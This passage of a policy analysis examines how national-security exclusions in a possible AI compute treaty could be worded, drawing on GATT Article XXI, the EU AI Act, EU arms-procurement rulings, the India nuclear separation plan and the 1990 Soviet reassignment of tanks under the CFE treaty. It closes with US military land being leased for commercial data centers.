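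Published criteria let outsiders challenge a state's exclusions, but these did little to constrain India. Under the plan, India refuses safeguards on two fast breeder reactors, which are designed to produce more plutonium than they consume. Its stated reason is that the technology is still in research and development, which would be a weak justification under a test based on security alone. Citing Ahmed's *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism* (2017), the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that India acknowledged three categories of facility to the IAEA in 2008: civilian under safeguards, civilian without safeguards, and military. India could therefore keep some facilities away from inspectors without claiming that they were military.

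The figure of 14 out of 22 can also mislead. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported experts' view that a credible separation depends on the types of facility as well as their number, because some pose greater risks. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) described concern that the plan could let India rapidly expand its capacity to make weapons material. A state could likewise open 14 of its 22 data centers to inspectors and keep most of its training capacity in the other eight.

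India accepted a stricter commitment than the United States or Britain in one respect. Its plan puts civilian facilities under safeguards "in perpetuity", so a reactor that India has declared civilian is supposed to stay that way. But India reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies fail.

### "Which it considers"

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the clearest example of how such an exclusion can be worded. It lets a government break its trade commitments to protect its essential security. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade law blog, quotes paragraph (b), under which a government may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The paragraph then lists three kinds of action: those relating to fissionable materials, those relating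 to the arms trade and military supplies, and those "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

A ground is self-judging if the state's own opinion settles whether it applies, and objective if others can compare the claim with the facts. The phrase "which it considers" makes at least part of Article XXI self-judging. How much of the sentence the phrase covered was unsettled until 2019, when a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled on Ukraine's 2016 challenge to Russian limits on goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan. According to the edited report in the WTO's *Russia* (2019), Russia argued that the panel could only note that Russia had invoked the article.

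The panel decided that the phrase does not extend to the three situations. A government has wide latitude to judge what its security requires, but whether there is a war or emergency is a question of fact. Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) quotes the panel's description of the clause as "not totally 'self-judging'". Russia still won because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine did amount to an emergency, so a clause with objective wording can still allow a genuine security claim.

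The position of the words "which it considers" in an AI treaty can determine how far other parties can dispute an exclusion. Suppose a clause lets a party exclude "any site which it considers sensitive, if the site processes classified military data". Other parties could dispute whether the site processes such data. If the clause instead covers "any site which it considers to be processing classified military data", the state's opinion settles the matter, and other parties could at most argue that the state did not act in good faith.

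Paragraph (a) of Article XXI also lets a government withhold any information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its essential security interests, and does not limit this right to listed situations. An AI treaty that copied both paragraphs might set an objective condition for an exclusion but let the state withhold all evidence about whether it meets that condition. Negotiators could prevent this by barring a state that withholds the evidence from claiming the exclusion.

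The United States would probably resist objective wording. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes it as largely alone in viewing Article XXI(b) as wholly self-judging. Past restraint is limited reassurance, because state practice under Article XXI changed without any amendment to the text. The Cato Institute observes that governments seldom invoked the security exceptions for more than seven decades, but that trade restrictions on security grounds have multiplied in recent years.

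### The argument for state discretion

The usual defense of self-judging exclusions is that no state will let others define its security. This defense rests on four premises, some of which are stronger than others.

A government is responsible for its country's safety, and foreign reviewers do not suffer if its secrets get out, which is a good reason to let each state decide what is secret. But other countries are at risk if an excluded site trains a forbidden model, so they have a claim to some say over the exclusion. Their claim was much weaker for American nuclear plants, because nothing the United States did with its nuclear material was forbidden.

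Another reason to let the state decide alone is that outsiders cannot judge some security claims without seeing secrets, such as what an intelligence agency wants a model to find. This reason is much weaker for facts such as how many chips the agency uses or whether they are in a separate hall. Governments also overestimate what they need to hide. Hansard (2000) records that, ten years after the British minister's refusal in 1990, the government gave Parliament a paper on past withdrawals, with dates, materials, quantities and reasons.

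Reviewers from rival states could reject honest claims out of hostility or use the review to gather intelligence. Negotiators should therefore choose reviewers carefully and limit them to narrow questions, especially if American and Chinese officials would judge each other's sites. A reviewer who may ask only whether military jobs run in a separate hall would learn little about the jobs.

The last premise is that powerful states will refuse to sign anything stricter, and that a treaty with a loose exclusion is better than no treaty. History supports the claim that they will refuse. Johnson's offer came with an exclusion, Congress insisted on one again for the Additional Protocol, and India made its own discretion a condition of the plan. Whether a loose treaty is better than none depends on how much a state can exclude. If Party A can exclude every large campus, its rivals would be limiting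 their own training with little assurance that Party A was doing the same. They could respond by using the exclusion just as freely, which would leave inspectors with only the small sites.

Each party has to accept its rivals' exclusions along with its own. So a government that worries more about a secret training run abroad than about a foreign inspector at home has a selfish reason to prefer an objective test. The United States and China probably don't see it that way in 2026, given how little either has agreed to so far. If neither does, a self-judging exclusion may be the only kind they would accept, and negotiators would have to look for protection elsewhere in the treaty.

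### Party A's campus under each wording

The table adapts the wording of each precedent to data centers and applies it to Party A's campus, where the defense ministry uses 10% of the capacity. In the last row, the condition about classified data replaces the situations listed in Article XXI.

| Wording | What other parties could dispute | Result for the campus |
|---|---|---|
| American: Party A edits the list "as it deems appropriate" | Almost nothing | Party A leaves it off the list without giving a reason |
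| British: "national security reasons only", for whole sites or parts | Whether the stated reason concerns security at all | Party A cites the ministry's jobs and decides whether to exclude one hall or the whole campus |
| Indian: no safeguards in a "larger hub of strategic significance" | Whether Party A followed its own criteria, though it has the final word | Party A calls the campus a strategic hub, which covers the commercial halls too |
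| Modeled on GATT: exclusion that Party A "considers necessary", if the site processes classified military data | Whether the site processes such data | The campus qualifies if any of the ministry's jobs use classified data |

The American wording makes relabeling unnecessary. Party A could exclude the campus even if the ministry canceled its contract, and could also exclude the country's other 9.5 million H100-equivalents. If Party A adopted definitions like the Pentagon's, the ministry's use of the campus would be enough to justify the exclusion on paper. The firm would not have to sell anything, move any chips or change its training plans.

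Party A could also let inspectors visit the campus for years, remove it from the list when the firm was ready to train a new model, and restore it afterward. A few months off the list would be long enough for a training run far above the level that the draft by Scher and colleagues bans. A rule like India's, under which a civilian site stays civilian, would prevent this at campuses Party A had already declared, but not at new ones.

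Under the British wording, the other parties could reasonably ask Party A to exclude only the military part of the campus. If the ministry's 50,000 H100-equivalents are in a separate locked hall, Party A could exclude that hall and leave the rest of the campus on the list. The wording does not require this, and if the firm's software spreads military jobs across the whole campus, Party A can answer that there is no separate part to exclude.

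The wording modeled on GATT is the only one in the table that lets other parties check a fact about the campus against evidence. Party A would probably still qualify, because the ministry's jobs may well involve classified data and the clause sets no minimum for how much of the campus they must use. If none of the jobs involved classified data, the ministry could meet the requirement by running a single classified job there.

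## Tests based on military purpose

Under a purpose test, a site qualifies for exclusion because of what its computing is for. This is the most natural condition for a national security exclusion, since governments want to protect particular work, not the chips and buildings themselves. Many laws and treaties contain such tests. How strict they are depends largely on a qualifying word, such as "exclusively" or "principally".

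### Four versions and one campus

Negotiators could choose among four versions:

- Exclusive purpose: a site qualifies only if all of its computing serves military or intelligence purposes.
- Primary purpose: a site qualifies if military or intelligence work is its main purpose, even if it also does other work.
- Specifically military by design: a site qualifies if the state intends it for military use and its equipment, or the model it trains, has features that someone designed or substantially modified for that use.
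- Any military purpose: a site qualifies if at least some of its computing serves a military or intelligence purpose, however little.

Each version of the test also needs to specify whether it applies to a whole data center campus, one of its halls or a single training run, because these can have different purposes. If the treaty leaves this open, a state will choose the largest unit that qualifies for the exclusion.

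The table applies the four versions to Party A's campus of 500,000 H100-equivalents, where the defense ministry buys 10% of the capacity and a firm trains a commercial model with the rest. In the third column, the ministry's chips have a locked hall to themselves. In the last column, the ministry has also ordered a military version of the firm's model.

| Version | Whole campus today | Ministry's hall (50,000 H100-equivalents) | Whole campus after the order |
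|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Fails | Passes | Fails as long as the firm also plans to sell the model |
| Primary | Fails | Passes | Passes if all work on the underlying model counts as military |
| By design | Fails | Passes only if its equipment or models differ from civilian ones | Fails, except for the stage that adapts the model |
| Any | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Party A can withhold 50,000 H100-equivalents under a test of exclusive military purpose and 500,000 under a test of any military purpose, although the chips do the same work in both cases. The primary-purpose test is the most sensitive to paperwork, since one purchase order might make a failing campus pass. The design test can be too strict, because a real military cluster with ordinary chips and software might fail it.

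If the firm's software spreads military jobs across the campus, the ministry would get no protection under the exclusive and primary tests until it moved its work. Those tests would therefore give it a reason to keep military work separate, while a test of any military purpose would give it a reason to mix military work with other work.

### Exclusive purpose in the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that the exemption depends only on the purpose, not on the type of organization. It can therefore cover a private contractor working for an intelligence agency.

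According to *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, a military system falls under the Act if someone uses it for civilian work or policing, even temporarily, and that user must make it comply. A system that a firm sells for both military and civilian purposes is covered from the start, but the armed forces' own use of it is not. In the Commission's example, a company that offers remote facial recognition to police forces and security agencies must comply with the Act, but an intelligence agency may still use the system outside it.

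On Party A's campus, the same approach would exclude the ministry's jobs and leave the firm's jobs open to inspection. That would be fair, but it is easier to do for a product than for a building. A regulator can examine facial recognition software at the company's offices without seeing how spies use it. If the ministry and the firm share the campus's chips, inspectors may not be able to examine the firm's jobs without seeing the ministry's.

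The word "exclusively" makes a false claim easy to refute, since the other parties need evidence of only one commercial job. It also makes evasion expensive. Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), expects suppliers that serve both security agencies and other public bodies to need at least two different systems, and doubts that it would be worth building one purely for national security just to avoid the Act. This argument is weaker for an AI treaty, because the Act mostly imposes compliance costs, while a treaty might forbid the training run, and a firm would pay much more to escape a ban.

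The Act also avoids the hardest question a treaty would face, which is what an AI system is being developed for. The Commission's first draft excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, objected to a later draft that added national security, arguing that no one can establish in advance that a technology is exclusively for that purpose. Its example was Pegasus, spyware nominally for national security that governments allegedly also used, and abused, in law enforcement. The final exclusion no longer depends on why someone developed a system. A separate paragraph leaves research and development outside the Act until the product reaches the market or enters service, so regulators rarely need to decide what a training run was for. A treaty that limits training would require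 that decision before or during the run.

A rule that brings a system back into scope when its use changes would not solve the problem, because it would catch the model only when it left the site, after the training was over. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes critics who think such checks come too late. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that regulators can no longer fully examine how a developer collected the data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that military AI already has to meet procurement and certification standards. But Party A would write and enforce those standards itself, and its rivals could not learn from them whether the training broke the treaty.

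### Two meanings of "primary"

A site's primary purpose can mean the use that takes up most of its capacity or the reason it exists. Party A's campus fails on both readings, because the firm uses 90% of it and would have built it anyway. If the ministry had instead commissioned the campus as a wartime reserve and rented 90% of it to the firm in the meantime, the campus would still fail on the first reading but could pass on the second, even though the firm's training would be just as commercial.

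The second reading can describe a real security need. Meershoek (2022), in *Why the EU Internal Market is Not the Correct Legal Basis*, describes how Ireland required oil importers to buy from its state-owned refinery. The European Court of Justice accepted the economic benefit to Ireland because it was secondary to securing the oil supply. In a seemingly similar case, the court rejected Greece's argument because it was economic. Courts can therefore rank a government's motives, but they rely heavily on the arguments the government presents, so a ministry with good lawyers would present its security motive first.

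Another way to determine an object's primary purpose is to examine its characteristics. Taxlive's *GD European Land Systems* summarizes a customs case about a turret system that a company imported for armored fighting vehicles and then used for them. To classify the turret as a part for such vehicles, the national court had to decide whether the turret's objective characteristics showed that it was "principally" intended for them. The importer's actual use was not decisive. By the same reasoning, renting a hall full of standard AI chips to an army would not make the hall primarily military.

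### Helicopters, turntables and specifically military goods

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, formerly Article 296, is the best-developed precedent for a design test. It lets a government take measures "it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests connected with the arms trade. Its wording is close to that of the GATT exception. Meershoek writes that until 1999 governments generally assumed the article put all military procurement outside EU law. That year, the European Court of Justice ruled against Spain, which had exempted military equipment from value added tax. The court held that the article covers only exceptional and clearly defined cases, and that a government must substantiate its claim.

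Two limits in the article make this possible. It applies to arms on a list drawn up in 1958, and Georgopoulos reports that the European Commission considers the list to include only purely military material. A government's measures also must not distort competition in products that are not "intended for specifically military purposes".

The European Court of Justice applied the second limit in *Commission of the European Communities v Italian Republic* (2008), known as *Agusta*. Italy had long bought Agusta helicopters without competitive bidding for bodies such as the coastguard, the fire brigades, the police and the forestry corps. It argued that the helicopters were exempt because they were dual-use. The court rejected this argument, which would in effect have exempted equipment with any military purpose. The helicopters were certainly for civilian use and only possibly for military use,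 and equipment whose military use is "hardly certain" must follow the ordinary rules. Those rules also apply to helicopters that a military corps buys for civilian tasks, so having a military buyer is not enough to exempt a purchase.

Italy also argued that competitive bidding would expose confidential production details. The court answered that Italy could have imposed a duty of confidentiality on the bidders. According to the European Court of Justice's press release *Italy is declared to be in breach of its Treaty obligations* (2008), Italy had not proved that secrecy was impossible in a competitive procedure. A treaty could treat managed access in the same way, by requiring a state to show why limits on inspection could not protect its secrets before it could claim an exclusion.

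In *Insinööritoimisto InsTiimi Oy* (2012), the CJEU, as the court is now called, added the design condition. Finland's armed forces had bought a tiltable turntable for electromagnetic measurements without competitive bidding. They intended to use it to test equipment in simulated combat, but it had a very similar civilian use. Heuninckx (2014) explains that the buyer must intend such goods solely for military use, and that their intrinsic characteristics must show that they were specially designed, developed or substantially modified for that use. The court left the Finnish courts to decide whether the turntable met the second condition. Teare, Nelson and Campos (2012), in *European Court of Justice Mandates Broader Use of Competitive Tendering*, add that competitive bidding must have been unable to protect the security interest at stake.

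Under these conditions, very little AI hardware would qualify. The *Guidance on Specially Designed for Military Use (SDfMU) update, February 2022* (2022), written for readers of EU countries' arms control lists, does not treat an item from an ordinary product line as specially designed for military use just because it passes a military standard. By the same reasoning, a commercial data center would not qualify just because it has permission to handle secret data. But the guidance does not apply where a national authority has already classified an item, so a treaty that copied it would also need to specify who decides whether an item qualifies.

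Models are harder to classify than hardware. An engineer can test whether a transistor withstands radiation, but can't tell from a general model's parameters which customer the developer intended it for. A version fine-tuned on intercepted messages is a better candidate for exclusion, since the fine-tuning is a modification for military use. The reasoning in *InsTiimi* would cover the modified version and the stage that produced it, but not the general model, just as a military turntable would not make the manufacturer's other products military.

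A design test can still miss commercial benefits. In a separate case about Italian state support for Agusta, the European Commission (2009) concluded that two helicopter research projects were military in nature but also affected the civilian market. The company eventually had to repay about €25 million, according to the headline of HeliHub's *AgustaWestland to pay back Eu25 million in EU subsidies* (2011). The case took more than seven years. Repayment was a sensible remedy for unfair competition, but it could not make up for a missed chance to inspect an AI training run.

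### A list of military functions

All four versions depend on what "military" means. ECNL complained that the AI Act's drafts never defined the term, and asked whether peacekeeping or humanitarian work by soldiers would count. A treaty could avoid some of these arguments by listing the functions it excludes, as the United States lists functions to decide which government computer systems fall under separate security rules.

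Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code defines a national security system as an information system that an agency, or a contractor or other organization acting on its behalf, uses or operates, and that meets at least one of three conditions. The first is that its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities, cryptologic activities related to national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. The second is that the system is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions, but this condition doesn't cover routine administration such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. The third is that the system is protected at all times by procedures for classified information.

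The exception for administration would matter a great deal in an AI treaty because armed forces use chatbots for much the same office work as everyone else. A ministry that used its share of Party A's campus to process personnel forms would have a weak claim to secrecy. The reference to work on an agency's behalf is also useful because it would cover a contractor that analyzed satellite images for the ministry, but not the firm's training of its own product.

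Other parts of the definition would also make relabeling easier. The word "involves" sets no minimum, so a single intelligence job could qualify the whole campus if it counted as one system. Party A could also make the firm's jobs eligible by running them on a classified network, because the rule on classified information depends on how the government protects a system. A treaty could keep the list of functions and the exception for administration, drop the rule on classified information, and apply the definition to each workload separately.

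Pretraining a general model is not on the list and does not clearly fall under any of the listed functions. A state would have to argue that the run involves intelligence activities because an intelligence agency will eventually use the model. That argument is too broad, because it would also cover making office chairs for the agency.

### Types and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention adds a physical check to a purpose test. Under Article II, toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons unless a state intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are "consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A state could therefore hold a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but a hundred tonnes would count as chemical weapons whatever purpose the state declared.

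For computing, the type would be the kind of work, such as inference, fine-tuning or pretraining, and the quantity would be the number of FLOP or chip-hours. A state claiming an exclusion would have to describe its need in these terms, and reviewers would compare the description with the site.

Suppose that Party A's ministry says it needs to fine-tune the firm's model on intercepted messages, and that this takes 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute used for all of DeepSeek-V3's training. At the cluster speeds assumed earlier, the ministry's 50,000 H100-equivalents could finish in less than six hours, and the whole campus could finish in about 34 minutes. Excluding the campus for 90 days would cover several thousand times the computing the ministry described. Even the ministry's own hall would have far more capacity than this job needs, although inference for thousands of analysts might use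 the rest.

This check is harder to satisfy by filling in a form than a requirement to state a purpose, because outsiders can estimate a large site's capacity from its power supply and chip purchases. The ministry would also struggle to explain why its work required the whole campus when it had bought only 10% of it.

However, Party A could claim a larger need. Chemists know roughly how much nerve agent a laboratory uses to test masks, but no one has a comparable figure for how capable an intelligence agency's model should be. More computing power usually produces a better model, and a ministry can always say that it needs a better one than its rivals have. It could then describe a full pretraining run as the military requirement, and the type and quantity of computing would match that stated need. For the most dangerous chemicals, the convention supplements its consistency test by limiting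 each state to one tonne for permitted purposes. A cap on excluded computing power would work in a similar way.

### Training before anyone has settled its purpose

The central objection to purpose tests is that pretraining often has no settled purpose when it happens. People may have different intentions for the same run. For example, the firm's managers may want a product, a ministry may want a tool for its analysts, and investors may want whatever sells. The managers may also wait for the first test results before they decide which products to build. In that case, even an inspector who could read every document and interview every manager couldn't determine the run's purpose, because it wouldn't have been decided yet.

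The objection applies more strongly to some runs than to others. If a state laboratory trains a model from scratch for an intelligence agency and no one has the right to sell it, the run's purpose is about as settled as when a shipyard builds a destroyer. In the ordinary commercial case, the purpose is uncertain largely because the firm is free to sell the model to anyone. If the firm gave up that right before the run started, in a contract the other parties could enforce, it would have a much better claim that the run was military.

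The treaty needs a default for everything else, and *Agusta* provides one. Under that ruling, equipment whose military use is hardly certain falls under the ordinary rules, and the government carries the burden of proof. If the treaty applied this to training, a run would be open to inspection unless the state could show that the run's military purpose was already settled. Party A could not show this for the firm's 90%, with or without the ministry's order for a military version.

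This default would deny the exclusion to some honest projects. A ministry that funds a general model because it doesn't yet know which agencies will need it may be unable to prove a specific military use, though it could still protect the stages that involve secrets. Under the opposite default, any plausible military use would be enough, and nearly every frontier model would qualify because almost any army could use one.

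### Evidence that could stand in for intention

Reviewers cannot observe a purpose, so they would have to infer it from other facts. The table compares five kinds of evidence by how easily a state or firm could use them to fake a military purpose and whether outsiders could obtain them without entering the site.

| Evidence | Cost of faking a military purpose | Available without access to the site? |
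|---|---|---|
| Training data | Low: add military documents to a general dataset | No, and the data may be the main secret |
| Evaluation targets (the tests a developer wants the model to pass) | Low: add some military tests | Rarely |
| Customers | Low to add a ministry, high to give up everyone else | Often, from product launches, sales and accounts |
| Deployment plans | Low for documents, higher for real preparations | Partly, from leases, hiring and equipment orders |
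| Scale relative to the stated need | Low: claim a larger need | Capacity often, the need only from the state |

Training data and evaluation targets relate most directly to the work itself, but in practice they are poor evidence of military purpose. A developer could add a few thousand field manuals to a commercial model's training data without making the model harder to sell. A developer that already checks its model for programming skill could add an exam on military planning in an afternoon. Genuine evaluations may also be very sensitive, because a rival could learn from them which tasks the agency wants to automate.

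To prove that its site deserves an exclusion, Party A would have to show reviewers the data and tests that the exclusion is supposed to hide. If it can show them safely, perhaps on a screen in a supervised room, then managed access may be enough and the site may not need the exclusion. If it cannot, the other parties have to take its word that the site qualifies. A neutral reviewer whom both sides trusted could reduce the problem, but the United States and China would have trouble agreeing on one.

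Evidence from the market is more useful because much of it lies outside the site. A firm that plans to sell a model to the public usually hires sales staff, signs up customers and reserves a lot of inference capacity. It can postpone some of this until training ends, but each month of delay gives its competitors time. A firm with shareholders also has to explain to them why it is spending billions, and falsely telling them that the model is only for the army would be expensive.

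Adding signs of a military purpose to a site is much easier than removing signs of a commercial one. A treaty could therefore list facts that disqualify a site, such as commercial customers for its computing or a firm's right to sell the resulting model. If any of those facts applied, a defense contract, a few classified files or a general's letter would not be enough to qualify the site. This works best with an exclusive test, because one commercial customer would prove little under a primary test and would be irrelevant under a test of any military purpose.

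### The case for purpose tests

Despite these problems, purpose tests have an advantage over more measurable tests because they are based on the reason for the secrecy. An intelligence agency's data are as sensitive on a contractor's chips as on its own, but a test based on who owns the chips could leave the contractor's work exposed while protecting an army payroll center. Purpose tests also remain relevant as chips and algorithms improve, whereas a limit in FLOP needs regular updates.

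Commercial models may share some of this sensitivity. Cheverton warns that registering the open-source or proprietary models that military tools are based on could pose a security risk if hostile actors got access to the register. This is a good reason to keep the link between a model and its military users confidential, but a weaker reason to keep inspectors away from the model's training, because they could examine the training without learning who would use the model.

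Defenders can also argue that false statements carry legal risks. If the treaty required a signed declaration that a site was exclusively military, a commercial contract could later prove it false. Officials and managers willing to stretch a vague term might hesitate to sign a specific false statement. Because of the declaration, employees would also know to report any commercial jobs they saw on the chips.

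How serious these consequences are depends on who can enforce them. If a firm deceives its own ministry, the ministry can cancel the contract or prosecute. If the ministry takes part in the deception, prosecutors in Party A are unlikely to act, and the other parties would need a tribunal or a right to challenge the exclusion. European experience suggests that a court helps but does not quickly change governments' habits. Five years after the ruling against Spain, a 2004 European Commission paper cited by Meershoek found that governments still used the arms exception "quasi-systematically".

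Competitors may be a better source of pressure. An engineering firm challenged the purchase in the Finnish turntable case, and the Commission opened its investigation into Italy's helicopter projects after a complaint. AI firms whose training was under inspection would have similar reasons to watch for a rival that had escaped it. They hire from the same small group of engineers, bid for the same customers and buy the same chips, so they might notice before any foreign government that a supposedly military campus was preparing a commercial product. Rival governments could learn of it only if the treaty let firms submit such evidence directly rather than through Party A's government.

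## Tests based on ownership, location or military assignment

A status test bases an exclusion on a formal fact about a site, such as who owns it, rather than on what its chips compute. Outsiders can often check such facts in a land register, a contract or an army's list of units. A state can also prove that it owns a building without showing what happens inside, whereas a purpose test may require it to reveal the work it wants to hide.

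These tests take four main forms. An ownership test covers sites that the state or its armed forces own, and a location test covers sites on military land. An assignment test covers sites that a military or intelligence organization controls. A classification test covers sites that the government has approved for secret work.

Each version needs further definition before anyone can apply it. The land under a data center, the building, the chips and the finished model can belong to four different parties. Control can mean that a military officer formally heads the organization, or that the defense ministry decides which computing jobs run. "Military land" could mean all the land the armed forces own or only the part inside the guarded fence.

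All four versions share a weakness: a government can change a site's status by signing an order, even if its chips keep running the same workloads. The Soviet Union changed the status of tanks in the same way in 1990.

### The Soviet reassignment of 1990

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery, armored combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states could have between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The states signed it on November 19, 1990, and exchanged detailed data on their forces at the same time. The Soviet Union left more than 6,000 items out of its count, according to the American legal analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*.

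According to a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Soviet High Command had moved three motor rifle divisions, which were ordinary army units, to the naval infantry. It had also created a coastal defense force and given it hundreds of tanks and guns. Soviet diplomats argued that this equipment was exempt from limits and inspection because the treaty did not cover naval units. They classed the armored vehicles of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated nuclear missiles, as internal security equipment.

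The Soviet argument about naval units had some basis, because the negotiators' mandate did not include naval forces as such. But the equipment was on land, and delegates had assumed during the talks that the limits applied to it. The other 21 signatories found no support for the Soviet position in the treaty's text or the negotiating record.

A side declaration guarded against the same maneuver with aircraft. It limited each group of states to 430 land-based naval aircraft, and any one country to 400, to keep the Soviet Union from moving air force planes to its navy. The treaty had no similar safeguard for tanks.

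The table shows what was still in dispute after the Soviet Union corrected its data in February 1991.

| Force | Tanks | Armored combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Coastal defense | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Civil defense | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All four | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |

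Published totals differ mainly because they refer to different dates. The Federation of American Scientists history gives 6,289 items at signature. In February 1991 the Soviet Union conceded that the limits applied to the equipment of DOSAAF, a paramilitary training organization, and to the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces, which probably accounts for the drop of 832. Lunev's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* gives a total of about 5,500 items and 3,738 for the naval infantry and coastal defense, which matches the first two rows. The Federation's history lists 1,791 vehicles for the rocket forces in one place, but the settlement lists 1,701, so the higher number is probably a misprint.

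The number of Soviet units open to routine inspection also fell, from about 1,500 to under 1,000, but the Soviet Union gave a different reason. Shortly before signature, it had moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, which was legal because no one had signed yet. Soviet diplomats said much of the equipment had come from specialized support units, which no longer held anything the treaty limited and so were no longer on the inspection list. The other delegations were suspicious, partly because the Soviet ambassador had told them in early October to expect 1,600 inspectable units at signature.

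The size of the list mattered because it determined how many inspections a state had to accept. According to a Senate report hosted on the Federation of American Scientists website, the quota for the first 120 days was 20% of a state's listed units. A cut from 1,500 units to 1,000 would reduce routine inspections in that period from 300 to 200. It would also reduce challenge inspections, since the treaty limited them to a percentage of the same quota. An AI treaty that based its quota on the number of declared sites would have the same flaw, because excluding a site would also reduce inspections of the remaining ones.

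### The settlement of June 1991

The signatories had 90 days to correct their data. In December 1990 the American negotiator, James Woolsey, flew to Moscow, where Defense Minister Dmitriy Yazov refused to change the Soviet position and suggested that the equipment might belong in a future treaty on naval forces. On February 14, 1991, the Soviet Union submitted new data that kept the main exemptions. The same day, Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate for ratification. In March, Baker told the Soviet foreign minister, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules."

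General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, brought a compromise to Washington in May. The signatories accepted it at a special conference the next month. The Federation of American Scientists history places the conference in The Hague on June 18, but the legal analysis places it in Vienna on June 14, which is the date on the statements.

Under the settlement, the naval infantry and coastal defense forces kept their equipment but could not exceed the numbers in the table. To compensate, the Soviet Union promised to remove 3,738 other items from its forces in the treaty area, the same number as those two forces held. The rocket forces could have up to 1,701 armored personnel carriers outside the treaty's limits. The naval infantry and coastal defense forces remained exempt from routine inspections but became subject to challenge inspections. Neither side had to give up its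 interpretation of the treaty, which Bush sent to the Senate on July 9.

The settlement also closed the loophole for the future by counting all land-based equipment of the types subject to limits "irrespective of assignment", unless the documents specified otherwise. An AI treaty could use the same words for its limits on training, so that transferring a data center to the defense ministry would not exempt it from those limits.

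That wording would not work for an exclusion that depends on assignment. Negotiators could instead ignore any reassignment made after a certain date. The date would have to be well before signature, since the Soviet Union had finished its reassignment before it signed. But states build large data centers every year, so a list fixed at that date would soon miss most of the important sites, including new ones with a genuine military role.

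The other signatories had advantages in 1991 that parties to an AI treaty might lack. They could still refuse to ratify the treaty, whereas a state that reassigned its data centers after an AI treaty took effect would face less pressure. The Soviet Union had disclosed the reassignment in its own data. Removing tanks elsewhere also made up for the exempt ones, but nothing similar could make up for a completed training run.

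Even with these advantages, the remedy was slow. Half of the 3,738 items had to be destroyed or converted within the treaty area, apart from 753 armored vehicles that needed only modification. Russia had also inherited a Soviet pledge to destroy thousands of weapons east of the Urals by the end of 1995. Six weeks before the deadline, Russia announced that it could not afford it, and the other states later accepted a new deadline of 2000.

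Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, claims that military leaders later used the same method to move divisions to the interior ministry, whose internal security forces the treaty treated separately. If so, the settlement only moved the problem to another ministry. But Lunev cites little beyond the treaty's text, so his claim is weak evidence.

### Commercial data centers on US bases

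The US armed forces are offering military land for commercial data centers, for reasons unrelated to any AI treaty. In January 2026 the Army invited bids for sites on four bases: Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas. The notice, *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (SAM Daily, 2026), offers 50-year leases under which the tenant finances, owns and operates the data center. The project must be viable without any commitment from the Army, whose stated objective is to maximize its financial return. DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations* reports an Army spokesperson's statement that these would be the first such leases for data centers on Army bases.

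The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) names the first two companies. The Army chose Carlyle, an investment firm, for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and CyrusOne, a data center operator, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. Both choices depended on further negotiations, which were still under way in mid-2026 according to CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*. According to a later report, In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, the Army leased the Fort Bliss land to Carlyle.

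The Army wants computing power instead of cash rent. The developers would provide a dedicated share of their capacity and could sell the excess commercially, according to an Army spokesperson cited in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*. At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, while the military would have a more secure portion, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

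Fort Bliss would be a very large mixed site. The Army hopes to start with about 100 megawatts of computing by late 2027 and wants a 3-gigawatt complex by 2029. If each H100-equivalent needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 3 gigawatts could power about 2 million of them, four times the capacity of Party A's campus.

AI data centers on Air Force land might have no military users. In October 2025 the Air Force offered land at five bases for up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*, and in April 2026 it added three sites in Alaska. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says that private firms will own and operate the centers at the first five bases, which "will primarily support commercial use". The Air Force neither requires nor guarantees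 its own use of the centers.

These plans are still expanding. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the Army offered land at nine bases for power plants and commercial data centers, this time with 25-year leases.

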